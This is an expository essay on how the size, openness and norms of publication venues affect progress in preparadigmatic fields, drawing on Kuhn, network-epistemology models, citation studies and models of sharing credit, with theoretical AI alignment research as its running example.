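# How publication venues affect progress in preparadigmatic research

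## What a preparadigmatic field is and what a publication venue does

A preparadigmatic field is one whose members do not yet agree on its problems, its methods or what would count as success. The word comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. The study of electricity was preparadigmatic in the early eighteenth century. Many researchers say the same today of theoretical research on making advanced artificial intelligence pursue the goals people intend.

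A publication venue is any regular place where researchers share their work, such as a journal, a conference, a preprint server (an online archive that doesn't require peer review), a forum, a mailing list, or even a draft that colleagues pass around. In an established field, researchers learn from their training what a good problem looks like and how to recognise a solution. Where no such training exists, more depends on who may take part in the venues where researchers read and criticise one another's work, what the editors or moderators accept, and whether anyone can find the work later.

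### Kuhn on science before a paradigm

Kuhn set out his account in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Electricity is his best-known example. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of electricity by friction as basic, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off the study of conduction. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic and had just as much trouble explaining conduction. A third started from conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid running through bodies, and struggled to explain attraction and repulsion. Most of these experimenters read each other's work, yet their theories had, in Kuhn's phrase, "no more than a family resemblance".

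Without an agreed theory, nobody could say which facts mattered, so investigators collected whatever was easy to find. The natural histories that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled in the seventeenth century listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complicated to explain for a long time. They also left out details that later proved important. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it. The bounce looked like a mechanical effect, and electricians recognised it as electrical repulsion only later.

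The lack of agreement also meant that an author had to rebuild the field from its foundations, justify each concept, and argue with rival schools as much as report on nature. This needed a whole book, written for anyone interested in the subject, as Benjamin Franklin's book on electricity was. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, with Franklin's theory widely accepted, electrical researchers could leave the foundations to textbook writers. They increasingly reported their results in articles for one another, and before the end of the century lay readers needed someone to explain these articles to them.

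Kuhn's theory of how sciences mature is partly a claim about publication venues. It holds that short specialist articles depend on an agreement that scientists lacked when they wrote the older books. Kuhn based this claim on historical cases, without measurements, and said that the change in scientists' writing had been "too little studied". The claim covers how agreement affects the form of publication, but not whether the form of publication can help or hinder agreement, which is the more pressing question for a field with no paradigm.

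Kuhn revised this account in a 1969 postscript. He now held that the rival schools of an early period also have paradigms, and that the kind of paradigm changes when the field matures. The mature kind identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. On this view, an immature field may contain several small groups whose members understand one another well. Kuhn thought communication between such groups was difficult and prone to misunderstanding, and a venue that only one school reads will not improve it.

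### Task uncertainty and mutual dependence

"Preparadigmatic" is close to a yes-or-no label, but the sociologist Richard Whitley, in a 1984 book, described fields by their degree of task uncertainty and mutual dependence. As summarised in *A diachronic study of historiography* (Colavizza, 2018), task uncertainty is low when most research tasks are fairly repetitive and have predictable outcomes, and high otherwise. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another, for example because they share a guiding theory, a set of questions or expensive central equipment.

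Experimental particle physics is a mature field on these measures. Its researchers work from one standard theory and share a few accelerators, so dependence is high, and much of the daily work is predictable. Academic history sits in the opposite corner. A historian can choose a period, a body of sources and a question without waiting for anyone else's results, and there is no general theory to say what the sources should show. (Historians may not want one, so "immature" describes a position on two scales and is no insult.)

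Stephan Fuchs, another sociologist, used the two measures to predict where competition for reputation leads. With high dependence and low uncertainty, researchers specialise and their results accumulate. With low dependence and high uncertainty, the field fragments because no shared theory connects new work. Fuchs expected permanent discovery where both are high and stagnation where both are low. A preparadigmatic field cannot lower its task uncertainty without making discoveries, but dependence looks easier to change. In principle, a venue where members of every school must face the same critics would raise dependence.

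Some evidence suggests that these differences are real. Pfeffer (1993) describes a survey in which Lodahl and Gordon asked academics in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank seven fields by their degree of consensus on theory and method. The respondents largely agreed on the ranking. Social scientists also reported less agreement than physical scientists about what their own courses should contain. These are opinions, but the answers about courses probably reflect more than reputation, because departments have to decide what to teach.

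### The jobs of a venue

Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet list four functions of scientific communication in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*. Registration dates a claim, so its author can show who had it first. Certification is a public signal that someone has checked the work. Awareness means that other researchers hear of it, and archiving keeps it available to later ones. In *Rethinking Scholarly Communication*, Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004) include reward as a fifth function, though it depends on the others because appointment committees count what journals have registered and certified. Neither list includes discussion, perhaps because both groups had the journal in mind, but it belongs there for researchers who are still arguing about foundations.

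The publisher of a printed journal did most of these jobs. It recorded the date of receipt, organised peer review and distributed the issue, and only archiving fell to libraries. The jobs can also be split between organisations. The preprint server arXiv, which opened in 1991, gives authors a dated claim and readers free access. Its checks are light, with peers endorsing would-be submitters and volunteers filtering the manuscripts. As Van de Sompel and colleagues describe, physics journals then often review and publish a version of the same manuscript, and so certify a paper that arXiv has already dated.

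The editors of the Alignment Journal, a journal for theoretical work on AI alignment that began inviting papers in 2026, have made this division a rule. Every submission must already be on arXiv or a similar server under its authors' names. Registration and most of the distribution therefore happen before review begins, and the editors add the review and a permanent version of record.

The Alignment Forum, which anyone can read but only approved members can post to directly, does a different set of these jobs. Posts appear immediately, with a date, and are debated publicly in the comments. But the forum does not reliably certify work. The founders of the Alignment Journal grant that a few pieces of informally reviewed work attract deep scrutiny, but say that all except the most popular often get no thorough expert review. They were promoting an alternative, so their judgement is not neutral,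 but it is plausible because commenters choose what interests them and no editor is responsible for finding reviewers for the rest.

### Size, openness and norms

Venues that do the same jobs can still differ in three properties. One is size, the number of people who take part. Measuring it requires counting writers and readers separately, because a forum with a few dozen regular writers may have thousands of readers. Kuhn guessed that communities that produce scientific knowledge typically have about a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer, so even a small venue can include everyone in a specialty.

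Openness depends separately on who may read, who may write, and whether other people can see unfinished work. Anyone may read arXiv, but a new author needs an endorsement to submit. A traditional subscription journal lets anyone submit, but it charges readers or their libraries and doesn't show them a manuscript until the editors accept it.

Norms are a venue's written and unwritten rules about what authors may claim, how others criticise those claims and who gets credit. The Alignment Journal's written norms require authors to state caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. Kuhn described an unwritten norm in the sciences of his day, when writing a book was more likely to damage a scientist's professional reputation than to improve it.

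### Quality, visibility and cumulativeness

A venue's effects on research are harder to observe than its properties. Judging the quality of a piece of work means asking separately whether it is correct and whether it is relevant to the problem it is meant to address, since even a correct proof can be irrelevant.

An independent check is the natural sign that a paper is correct. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system in support of its central claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as about 28 percent. One person did the coding, and the papers were applied work, for instance on training models from human feedback. A paper can hardly cite a check that someone else makes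 after it comes out, so a count of this kind will miss some. Checking that a paper is correct also does not show that it is relevant. The best sign of relevance is probably use by researchers who do not share the author's approach, but this takes years to appear and may never do so among rival schools, even for good work.

A piece of work is visible when the people who could use or criticise it come across it. Downloads, page views and comments are easy to count, but the counts do not identify the readers. A paper can get ten thousand views without reaching the one person who would have spotted its mistake, so a draft sent to five well-chosen colleagues may be more visible in this sense.

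Cumulativeness is the extent to which later work uses, corrects or extends earlier work instead of starting again. Citations are the usual sign of it, but they can overstate or understate it. Kuhn's electricians knew each other's writings, so an index of who mentioned whom might have made the field look more unified than it was. Colavizza found something like the opposite among historians. He measured how strongly shared references connected articles in fifteen journals from five specialisms, from the 1950s to 2016. These connections weakened steadily, as Fuchs's theory predicts for a fragmenting field, but similarity in the wording of titles and abstracts held steady. Colavizza speculates that historians go on integrating new work through shared vocabulary and narratives, which a reference list does not capture. His comparison of wording used less data, with only one journal for each specialism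 and nothing before 1999, so it gives a reason to distrust citation counts on their own but does not prove that history is a cohesive field.

### Foundational alignment research

Foundational alignment research is theoretical and conceptual work on what it takes for advanced AI to pursue intended goals. It includes decision theory, which is the study of how an agent should choose, and theories of what makes a system goal-directed. One question is when a machine would let its owner switch it off, given that it can't pursue its goal while off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, has studied this as a game between the machine and its owner. Another question is how an agent should decide when the world is more complicated than any model the agent can hold. Standard Bayesian methods usually assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent is considering. Vanessa Kosoy, a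 mathematical alignment researcher, developed a framework called infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel for cases where it is not. Hadfield-Menell and Kosoy are both senior editors of the Alignment Journal. Its statement of scope includes a test for foundational work, which is whether the claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted from the paper.

People in the area call it preparadigmatic because they have no shared tools. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, writes in *Pre-paradigmatic* that there is no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods with which researchers make progress. The group does see agreement on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm, which is why many of its own projects are searches for definitions.

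Even this may overstate how much the field agrees. A commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon*, an early announcement of the Alignment Journal, objected to the name, arguing that "alignment" refers to the fairly specific task of matching an AI's values to human ones, and that a lot of foundational work is not about that task, though the researchers doing it hope it will eventually help. The boundaries of the wider field are also unclear. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many safety researchers would accept a simple definition of AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, but the field often treats some work that fits this definition as marginal or as not safety research at all.

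One objection to borrowing Kuhn's word "preparadigmatic" for alignment research comes from his own chapter. When Kuhn linked specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum to a group's first paradigm, he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside science. Alignment research seems to belong with these fields, since most people take it up because they want AI systems to be safe. If so, "preparadigmatic" suggests a later stage that may never come, and the founding of a journal is no evidence that the field has reached it. Kuhn also limited the link to the period before journals and societies acquired a prestige of their own, which he thought had happened recently. That prestige gives a group reason to want them with or without a paradigm.

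The objection is weaker against the field's theoretical work. Statisticians and philosophers were asking how an agent should reason under uncertainty well before anyone needed the answer for AI safety, and a good enough theorem could settle parts of the question for every school, though how paradigms form is itself disputed. Kuhn's description of the early state, with rival schools that each start from their own first principles, also fits the field now, whether or not a paradigm ever follows.

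## How the size and connectedness of a research community affect its ideas

On average, authors in a large research community have the same number of readers as authors in a small one. Suppose a venue has N members, each of whom writes k posts a month and reads r. Together they write Nk posts and do Nr readings, so the average post has r/k readers whatever N is. But as N grows, each member sees a smaller share of the output, since they still read only r of the Nk posts.

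If each member of a research community writes 2 posts a month and reads 30, the average post has 15 readers whether the community has 20 members or 2,000. But each member reads 75 percent of the 40 posts that a community of 20 produces each month, and only 0.75 percent of the 4,000 that a community of 2,000 produces. If members choose their reading at random, these percentages are also the chances that the one colleague who could spot a particular mistake reads the post that contains it.

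Combining ideas gets harder too, because somebody has to read two posts to notice that one solves a problem in the other. The expected number of people who have read any given pair is roughly N(r/Nk)², or r²/(Nk²), which is about 11 in the small group and 0.1 in the large one. The large group still makes more connections in total because it has a hundred times as many readers, but nobody has read both posts in most of its eight million or so pairs.

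Many venues rank posts by popularity, often by counting votes, so readers don't choose at random. Ranking doesn't change the average number of readers per post, but it makes readership very unequal. If half of all reading in the group of 2,000 goes to the most popular 1 percent of posts, each of those 40 posts has 750 readers, and the other 3,960 average fewer than eight each. If everyone read only the top 30, the remaining 3,970 would have no readers at all. The most popular posts also tend to extend their lead, since people find them first. But ranking gives members more posts in common to discuss. When half of all reading goes to the top 40, about 280 people read any given pair of them. A group of 20 hardly needs a ranking, because its members read most of the posts anyway.

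This arithmetic leaves out a lot, including that some people write far more than others. But it suggests that anything that makes writing easier without making reading easier will lower the average readership, because r/k falls when k rises. It also suggests why large communities break up. If the 2,000 members split into a hundred groups of 20, each member can again read 75 percent of their group's work, but will miss everything from the other 99 groups.

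### Small groups and invisible colleges

Around 1970, sociologists looked for small, close-knit groups of scientists. Derek de Solla Price, who studied the growth of the scientific literature, had used the term "invisible college" for researchers who keep in informal contact across institutions. In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared several close-knit groups and concluded that a small group can bring about a major change in its discipline. Mullins also studied the phage group, the biologists and physicists who worked on bacterial viruses in the 1940s and helped found molecular biology.

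Mullins went on to describe how a group becomes a specialty. According to the summary in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a cluster of researchers develops its own culture, wins support and recruits students. Once the students succeed in their own right, the work outgrows its first institution and the cluster disperses. A group needs a research programme to succeed, and most groups fail.

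The high failure rate limits what Griffith and Mullins's cases can prove. They studied groups that changed their disciplines, so their cases can show that a small group is sometimes enough to change a discipline, but not that small groups do better than large ones. Many equally close-knit groups may have failed, and historians seldom write about those.

Diana Crane's *Invisible Colleges* (1972) was more systematic. According to Information Matters' *Prosopography for Mapping Science and Visibilizing Invisible Colleges Part 2* (2021), Crane used surveys and citation data to document how communication networks grew in two fields, rural sociology and the mathematics of finite groups. In both, a few very productive researchers kept in touch with one another and linked the smaller circles of collaborators around them, so a newcomer could reach most of the field through those few.

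Two fields are a small sample, and finite group theory is a poor stand-in for a field without a paradigm because its members agree on what a proof is. The direction of cause is also unclear. A field may be loosely organised because it is just starting or nearly finished, in which case its organisation follows its growth instead of producing it. Quality Research International lists another objection that matters for venues, which is that studies of invisible colleges tend to assume a result becomes legitimate by circulating within the group. A hundred colleagues may pass around a draft without any of them checking it.

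### What happens in very large fields

Some fields, at the other extreme, publish tens of thousands of papers a year. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. The papers came from the Web of Science, a citation database that sorts them into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it in a year.

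Citations were distributed more unequally in larger fields. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the least-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent.

The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each subject's fifty most-cited papers with the following year's, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Some new papers still reached the top 0.1 percent, and they did so faster in larger fields. For papers published in 1980, the predicted median time to get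 there was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers and less than a year in a field of 100,000. Papers in very large fields therefore seem to become famous soon after publication or not at all, rather than gradually as readers find them through other papers' references.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers and reviewers with too much to read understand a new paper by relating it to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to those papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention before any has had time to spread.

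Fields usually grow as they get older, though, and an older field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age by comparing different years within the same subject. A tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation, about the same as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would account for 0.18 of the 0.49 difference between small and large fields. Size probably matters, but more than half of the raw difference seems to come from age or the kind of field.

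Their finding about originality is less secure. It relies on a disruption index, which is positive if later papers tend to cite a paper without citing its sources, and negative if they tend to cite both. The predicted share of papers with a positive score fell from 49 percent in fields of 1,000 papers a year to 13 percent in fields of 100,000. But *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that denser citation networks and new citation habits distort the index. An author who lists sixty references is more likely to cite both a paper and its sources than one who lists twenty, however original the paper is. The criticism concerned a reported decline in disruption over time, but it also applies to field size if authors in larger fields cite more.

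Later data support the finding about leading papers. In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) used a different database, OpenAlex, and found that the top-50 lists had become more stable in every discipline they examined. The average age of the papers that together received 80 percent of a year's citations rose by almost five years. They also simulated a literature in which authors find some papers by chance and others because they are already well cited. In the simulation, exponential growth alone made the leading papers older, so growth could be a cause even without search engines or career pressures. Yet the share of papers with no citations in their first two years had fallen. New papers in a growing field do find some readers, but they are less likely to become papers that everyone knows.

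None of these studies looked closely at communities of a few dozen people. A young theoretical field is at or below the bottom of Chu and Evans's size range, where the leading papers change most. Turnover among leading papers is also an unreliable measure of progress. Molecular biology has kept advancing even though, as Chu and Evans point out, the same article has been its most cited every year since 1982. In a field without a paradigm, the leading papers might change every year because each school keeps starting again.

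### Zollman's model

A small community in which everyone sees all the work is not always ideal, even if the trouble with large communities is that each member sees too little of it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman described one such case in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

A group of medical researchers has an old treatment and a new one. They all know that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, for example 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time. It is better, but nobody knows this, and each researcher starts with a different estimate of the probability that it is.

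In every round, each researcher uses the treatment they currently think is better. They then use their own results and those of their neighbours in the network to update their estimates by Bayes' rule. This means multiplying the odds that the new treatment is better by the probability of the results if it is better, divided by their probability if it is worse. Researchers learn only from trials of the new treatment, because the success rate of the old one is already known. If everyone goes back to the old treatment, learning stops and the group never returns to the new one, even though it is better.

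Zollman illustrates this with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. C and D therefore try the new treatment, and each gets an unlucky result that has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds, so hearing both lowers D's odds from about 1.94 to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The others started out less confident, so all four now prefer the old treatment. If the new treatment is in fact better, the chance that both results are unlucky is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

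If the four sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, each hears only from two neighbours, and C and D never hear from each other. D then has only one bad result to consider. The odds fall to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and D keeps testing.

| Researcher | Starting probability | After the bad results, all connected | After the bad results, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
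| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The ring gives the better treatment one more chance. If D's next trial goes just as badly, which will happen 40 percent of the time, D gives up as well. The outcome also depends on the seating order. In the order A, B, C, D, the two unlucky researchers are neighbours, and the ring abandons the new treatment as quickly as the fully connected group does.

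Zollman simulated each type of network 10,000 times. Rings settled on the better treatment more often than fully connected groups of the same size, but took much longer. A wheel, which is a ring in which one member exchanges results with everybody, fell between the two in both reliability and speed. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that a network has. Of the five most reliable six-person networks, four had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

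Someone whose posts everyone reads is much like the member at the centre of the wheel. Bala and Goyal found that such people can mislead even an infinitely large community, because everyone sees their unlucky results at once. In Zollman's small networks, though, having some members with many more links than others did not predict failure after controlling for the total number of links. An unequal forum might therefore do no worse than an equal one whose members read just as much.

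Sparse networks do better in the model because they preserve disagreement for a while. Zollman later called this transient diversity, meaning that members of a group pursue different options long enough to learn about each, and then converge. Both the diversity and the convergence matter. In a 2010 paper, Zollman got the same benefit by giving the researchers very strong initial opinions, so that a few bad results could not change their minds. With opinions that strong, the fully connected network became the most reliable. Strong opinions combined with a sparse network were the worst arrangement, since the researchers often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

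This second result may matter more than the first for a field without a paradigm. The schools of electricity Kuhn described were committed to their own starting points and were already diverse. If that is typical, better communication between schools should help. But mistrust is an obstacle. In simulations for *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), which also build on Zollman's model, researchers who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth.

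### How often the effect occurs

Zollman's simulations used two treatments that were almost equally good. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated them with a wider range of settings and at least 10,000 runs of each. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent.

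The ring's advantage also shrank as groups grew. In groups of 100, with the treatments as close as in Zollman's original simulations, 100 percent of rings and 99.12 percent of fully connected groups found the better treatment, but the fully connected groups took an average of 20 rounds and the rings took 1,977. Smaller batches of trials made the ring's advantage larger, since short runs of data are more often misleading. The fully connected group never found the better treatment more often than the ring in these simulations, but for most settings the only difference was that the ring was slower.

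Limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, they get little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues think many real communities don't meet these conditions, but a young theoretical field may well do so, with a few dozen people, a handful of results a year, and approaches that are hard to compare.

Even there, cutting communication may be the wrong remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They would rather have some researchers keep exploring an unpopular approach, or have everyone wait for enough data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Both keep options open and let everyone see all the evidence. An earlier version of their paper, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published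 version is more careful, rightly, because the simulations don't show which real communities they resemble.

For years, peptic ulcer research seemed to offer a historical case that would help to settle that. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand people. On the usual account, which Zollman adopted in 2010, this widely read study persuaded doctors to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it.

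Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether doctors still believed in the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The bacterial theory had almost disappeared from this literature before Palmer's study, though research in other languages might look different.

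Radomski and colleagues could not think of a good replacement for the ulcer case, because when scientists wrongly reject a theory, some of them usually hold out and the result is a controversy. They also point out that the researchers in Zollman's model cannot criticise a study and can only add its result to their evidence. In real research, an error that spreads widely reaches more people who can correct it. Other doctors, for example, already knew that Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for finding the bacteria that cause ulcers.

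### Experiments on networks

A different kind of model gives researchers many possible solutions instead of two. The solutions form a landscape in which height stands for quality. A hard problem has many hills, and someone who only walks uphill may get stuck on a low one. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching such landscapes in 2007. Their agents copied someone they were connected to who was doing better, and otherwise tried small changes. Well-connected groups improved quickly, but everyone soon ended up on the same hill. Poorly connected groups were slower but found better solutions in the end, much as in Zollman's model.

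Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this idea on people in 2012. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 played a game in which they searched a map for hidden oil. Players could see what a few others had found, and Mason and Watts varied how quickly information could spread through the group. The faster networks did better, even though the map had features that should have favoured the slower ones. Mason and Watts attributed this to how people chose between copying and exploring. The shape of the network affected those choices, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents followed a fixed rule.

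The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because simulated agents who always copy a better neighbour lose their diversity quickly, and real players may not. The experiment shows that a conclusion about networks depends on an assumption about how people behave, and the players' behaviour is probably a better guide than the agents' rule. But a game that lasts minutes is weak evidence about researchers who build careers on one approach.

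Other experiments support slower networks. Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone found in 2008 that less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Surveying the area in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman concludes that models and experiments consistently find that diversity helps with difficult problems, and that limiting information can sometimes provide it. He counts Mason and Watts among the supporting experiments, but they reported that their faster networks did better. The evidence on limiting information is therefore more mixed than the survey suggests. The case for diversity itself is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any one way of producing it.

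Zollman also points out an incentive problem. Exploring an unpromising approach puts the individual researcher at a disadvantage but benefits the whole group. Researchers acting in their own interest will therefore explore too little, whatever network they are in. A venue might be able to change this by giving credit for careful work on unpopular approaches, including work that fails.

### When nobody agrees what success is

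In both the treatment model and the landscape model, people can see how well an option has worked. Zollman wrote in 2007 that this assumption was "of little concern", since a payoff can stand for any experimental result that is more likely on one theory than on another. But his four researchers also agree on how likely each result would be if the new treatment were better and if it were worse. Members of a preparadigmatic field often don't agree on how likely a result would be under each theory.

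Suppose two researchers both think an approach to the theory of agency has a 0.5 probability of being promising, and then read the same five theorems about idealised agents. The first thinks each theorem is one and a half times as likely to appear if the approach is promising as if it is not. The second thinks such theorems come most easily to people who have lost touch with real agents, and so considers each one only two thirds as likely to appear if the approach is promising. After five theorems, the first researcher's probability is 0.88 and the second's is 0.12. They began in agreement and now disagree sharply, although both read the same theorems and followed Bayes' rule correctly.

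Part of Zollman's result still holds. If the last person working on an approach stops, the field learns nothing more about it, whatever standard of success its members use, so there is still a reason to keep several approaches going. But it no longer follows that a sparse network is more reliable. A reliable network is one that settles on the better option, and the members have no shared way to recognise that option or to tell when they have explored enough alternatives to converge.

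Another danger is that researchers who can't tell which approach works will choose the popular one. Economists have studied this in models of information cascades, where people see what others choose but not the evidence behind the choice. Suppose each person draws a few marbles from a bag and announces in turn which colour is more common. If the first few say red, someone who has drawn mostly blue may reasonably say red too, and so may everyone after that. The group can end up wrong even if its combined draws pointed to the right answer. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the models predict, though some people follow their own evidence, which helps those who come after them.

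A count of readers or supporters leaves out their reasons. Researchers who publish their reasons let readers apply their own standards to the evidence, and may discover that their disagreement is about the standards. Zollman's survey describes simulations by Annemarie Borg and colleagues in which scientists exchange arguments instead of payoffs. Whether communication helps in these simulations depends partly on whether the scientists are willing to share arguments against their own current position.

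## Who may read, who may write, and what is kept private

In Zollman's model, two connected researchers always see each other's results, but links in real venues can run one way. Thousands of people may read a forum where only a few dozen can post, and an author may show colleagues a draft months before anyone else sees it. Venues combine permissions to read, write and see unfinished work in many ways.

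| Venue | Who may read | Who may write | Who sees unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription journal | Subscribers | Anyone may submit, but editors choose | Editors and reviewers |
| arXiv | Anyone | Endorsed authors | Anyone, though most manuscripts are complete |
| LessWrong, a public forum | Anyone | Anyone with an account | Anyone |
| Alignment Forum | Anyone | Approved members | Anyone |
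| Closed email list | Members | Members | Members |
| Shared draft | People the author invites | The author, with comments from those invited | People the author invites |

The Alignment Forum and a closed email list, such as one that some alignment researchers used to discuss decision theory, both limit who can write. But an outsider can read everything on the forum and reply elsewhere. Someone who isn't on the email list may spend months on a problem without knowing that its members have already solved it.

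A venue that anyone can read but few can write for also avoids the limit on average readership. If only 40 members of the earlier community of 2,000 could write, they would produce 80 posts a month, and the average post would have 750 readers instead of 15. The community would lose whatever the other 1,960 people would have written, including their corrections.

Reaching more readers takes an author little extra effort. In *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, Brian Tomasik (2012) argues that public conversations are a public good, and encourages people to hold any discussion that isn't sensitive where others can read it. He acknowledges that reading one piece leaves less time for others, so a new introduction to a familiar topic has to be better than the existing ones. He is less worried about new ideas, since even a few readers may remember a good one and pass it on.

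### Whether sharing early pays

Sharing findings may be good for a field but bad for the person who shares them. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm among scientists that findings belong to the whole community, and later surveys found that over 90 percent of scientists recognise it. But scientists credit a discovery only to whoever publishes it first, so someone who shares an early result may help a rival get the credit. To avoid this, Galileo announced what he had seen at Saturn in 1610 as an anagram, which secured his priority without revealing the observation to his rivals.

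The philosopher Michael Strevens concluded that scientists would all be better off if everyone shared early, but that each of them has a reason not to. On this view, it takes something like a social contract to make them share. Remco Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that they often need no contract, because they can publish parts of a discovery and get credit for each part. ("Communism" was Merton's name for the norm.)

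In Heesen's model, scientists compete to finish a project whose stages they must complete in order. Each stage takes a random amount of time, and a scientist who works at speed λ₁ beats a rival who works at speed λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). Whoever finishes a stage can publish it, which earns the credit but lets everyone else move on to the next stage. They can instead keep the result secret and start the next stage alone, but a rival may then catch up and publish first.

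Suppose A and B are equally fast, the project has two equally long stages worth 16 units of credit each, and A has just finished the first. If A publishes, A gets 16 units and an even chance of 16 more, so the expected total is 24. If A keeps the result secret, there is a 50 percent chance that A will finish the second stage before B finishes the first, and collect all 32. Otherwise B catches up and publishes the first stage, and A has an even chance of getting the last 16. The expected total is then 20, so A should publish.

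A should keep quiet if the second stage is much quicker than the first, because B is then less likely to catch up in time. A should also keep quiet if only the final result earns credit.

| Stages and credit | A's expected credit from publishing | A's expected credit from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit, equally long stages | 24 | 20 |
| Equal credit, second stage takes a third as long | 24 | 26 |
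| All 32 units for the second stage, equally long stages | 16 | 24 |

Heesen proves that, for any number of scientists and stages, publishing every stage immediately is the only equilibrium (where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone) if later stages never earn more credit per unit of expected time than earlier ones. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with equal credit, for instance, scientists benefit from secrecy only if the second stage takes less than half as long as the first.

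Heesen notes that the condition can fail in practice because the person who puts everything together may get a large share of the credit. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theoretical idea behind the laser and then lost the race to build one, apparently in part because their paper spurred on other teams. Strevens also objects that credit for publications gives scientists no reason to share what journals don't print, such as raw data and details of methods. Heesen replies that scientists do share much less of this material, and that anyone who wants them to share more should give them credit for it.

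In a field without a paradigm, it is hard even to tell whether the condition holds, because researchers who disagree about the problem won't agree on what counts as a stage towards solving it or how much credit a stage deserves. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gave an example in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). Soares knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main result was that its authors had become a little less confused about something. One reason was that such clarifications usually sound obvious once stated.

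Secrecy also gives a researcher little advantage if hardly anyone else is working on the same problem, as may be the case in a small theoretical field. The main obstacle to sharing early is then probably the work of writing up a half-formed idea for no reward. Heesen's model leaves out this work because publication takes no time in the model.

### The RNA Tie Club

Showing unfinished work to a few colleagues takes less effort than publishing it. In 1954, the physicist George Gamow founded the RNA Tie Club to work out how the order of the four kinds of base in DNA determines the order of the twenty kinds of amino acid in proteins. The club had one member for each amino acid, plus four honorary members for the bases. The members never met as a group, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, but Francis Crick sent them drafts to get their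 reactions.

Gamow had suggested in print that amino acids fit directly into cavities along the DNA. In January 1955, Crick criticised this idea in a note to the club, *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*. He proposed instead that each amino acid travels on a small adaptor molecule, which finds the right place by pairing with the bases there, and that special enzymes attach the amino acids to their adaptors.

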